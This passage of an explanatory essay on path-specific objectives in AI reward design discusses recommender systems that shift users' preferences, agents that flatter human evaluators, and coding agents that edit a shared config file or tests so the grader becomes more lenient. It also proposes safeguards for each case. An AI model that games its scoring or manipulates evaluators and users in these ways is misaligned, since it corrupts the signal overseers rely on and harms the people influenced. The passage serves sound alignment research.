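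These small, deliberately constructed examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. They also assume that the designer knows all the reward functions and how they change, so better data about people's preferences would not by itself remove the difficulty.

The paper also notes that a different story about the same mathematics can change which behaviour seems right. Suppose Bob is a child who hates piano practice and values the first lesson at −100, but then comes to love it and values each later lesson at +100. The numbers and arrows are the same as before, but many people would now approve of the influence. A rule based only on the diagram and the rewards must treat conspiracy theories and piano lessons alike. The designer can add a variable, such as whether the new preference rests on true beliefs, but must again judge which differences matter.

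### Making the judgement explicit

A designer who uses ordinary training in practice approves every causal path from the agent's actions to its reward, including paths that nobody considered, because an agent that maximises return gets credit for all of them. With a path-specific objective, the designer has to write down which paths count, and other people can then object to particular choices.

In their recommender example, Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but not users' loyalty. Someone worried about compulsive use could object that loyalty, which determines how often users return, is delicate too. Part of this disagreement is factual, since researchers can study whether people return because the service is useful or because they find it hard to stop. The rest is about which reasons for returning are acceptable. Drawing the path lets the two sides see that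 they disagree about loyalty and look for evidence on the factual part, which would be harder if the designer had reported only a total engagement score.

Other people can dispute the list of paths only if they can see and understand it. A long diagram full of technical variables could hide a moral choice as effectively as a reward function does. The designer also needs to give reasons for the labels, because readers can't tell from "goodwill: cut" whether the designer objects to all goodwill or only to goodwill won by compliments.

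The boundary around a scoring program is much clearer than those inside an evaluator's mind. The program is a good candidate for its own node because it passes the modularity test, meaning a designer can change it without changing the work. In most training runs, nobody wants the agent to edit the program, so cutting that path removes no useful influence.

Even in software, the designer may have to create the boundary between the work and the scoring rule. Suppose a coding agent's program and its grader both read a time limit from the same configuration file. Raising the limit might be a sensible way to let the program finish a long calculation, but the same edit also makes the grader more lenient. The designer can separate the two effects by giving the grader its own copy of the file, which the agent can't change.

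A designer can do something similar with human evaluators by having an editor remove compliments from reports before anyone rates them. This works when the editor can recognise and delete the flattery, but not when the true information in a report is itself flattering.

The purpose of the task can also change an otherwise clear boundary between legitimate and illegitimate paths. An agent assigned to repair faulty tests has to edit them, so cutting every path through the tests would remove all credit for the repair. Its designer could instead treat the tests as part of the work and score them with separate checks that the agent can't reach.
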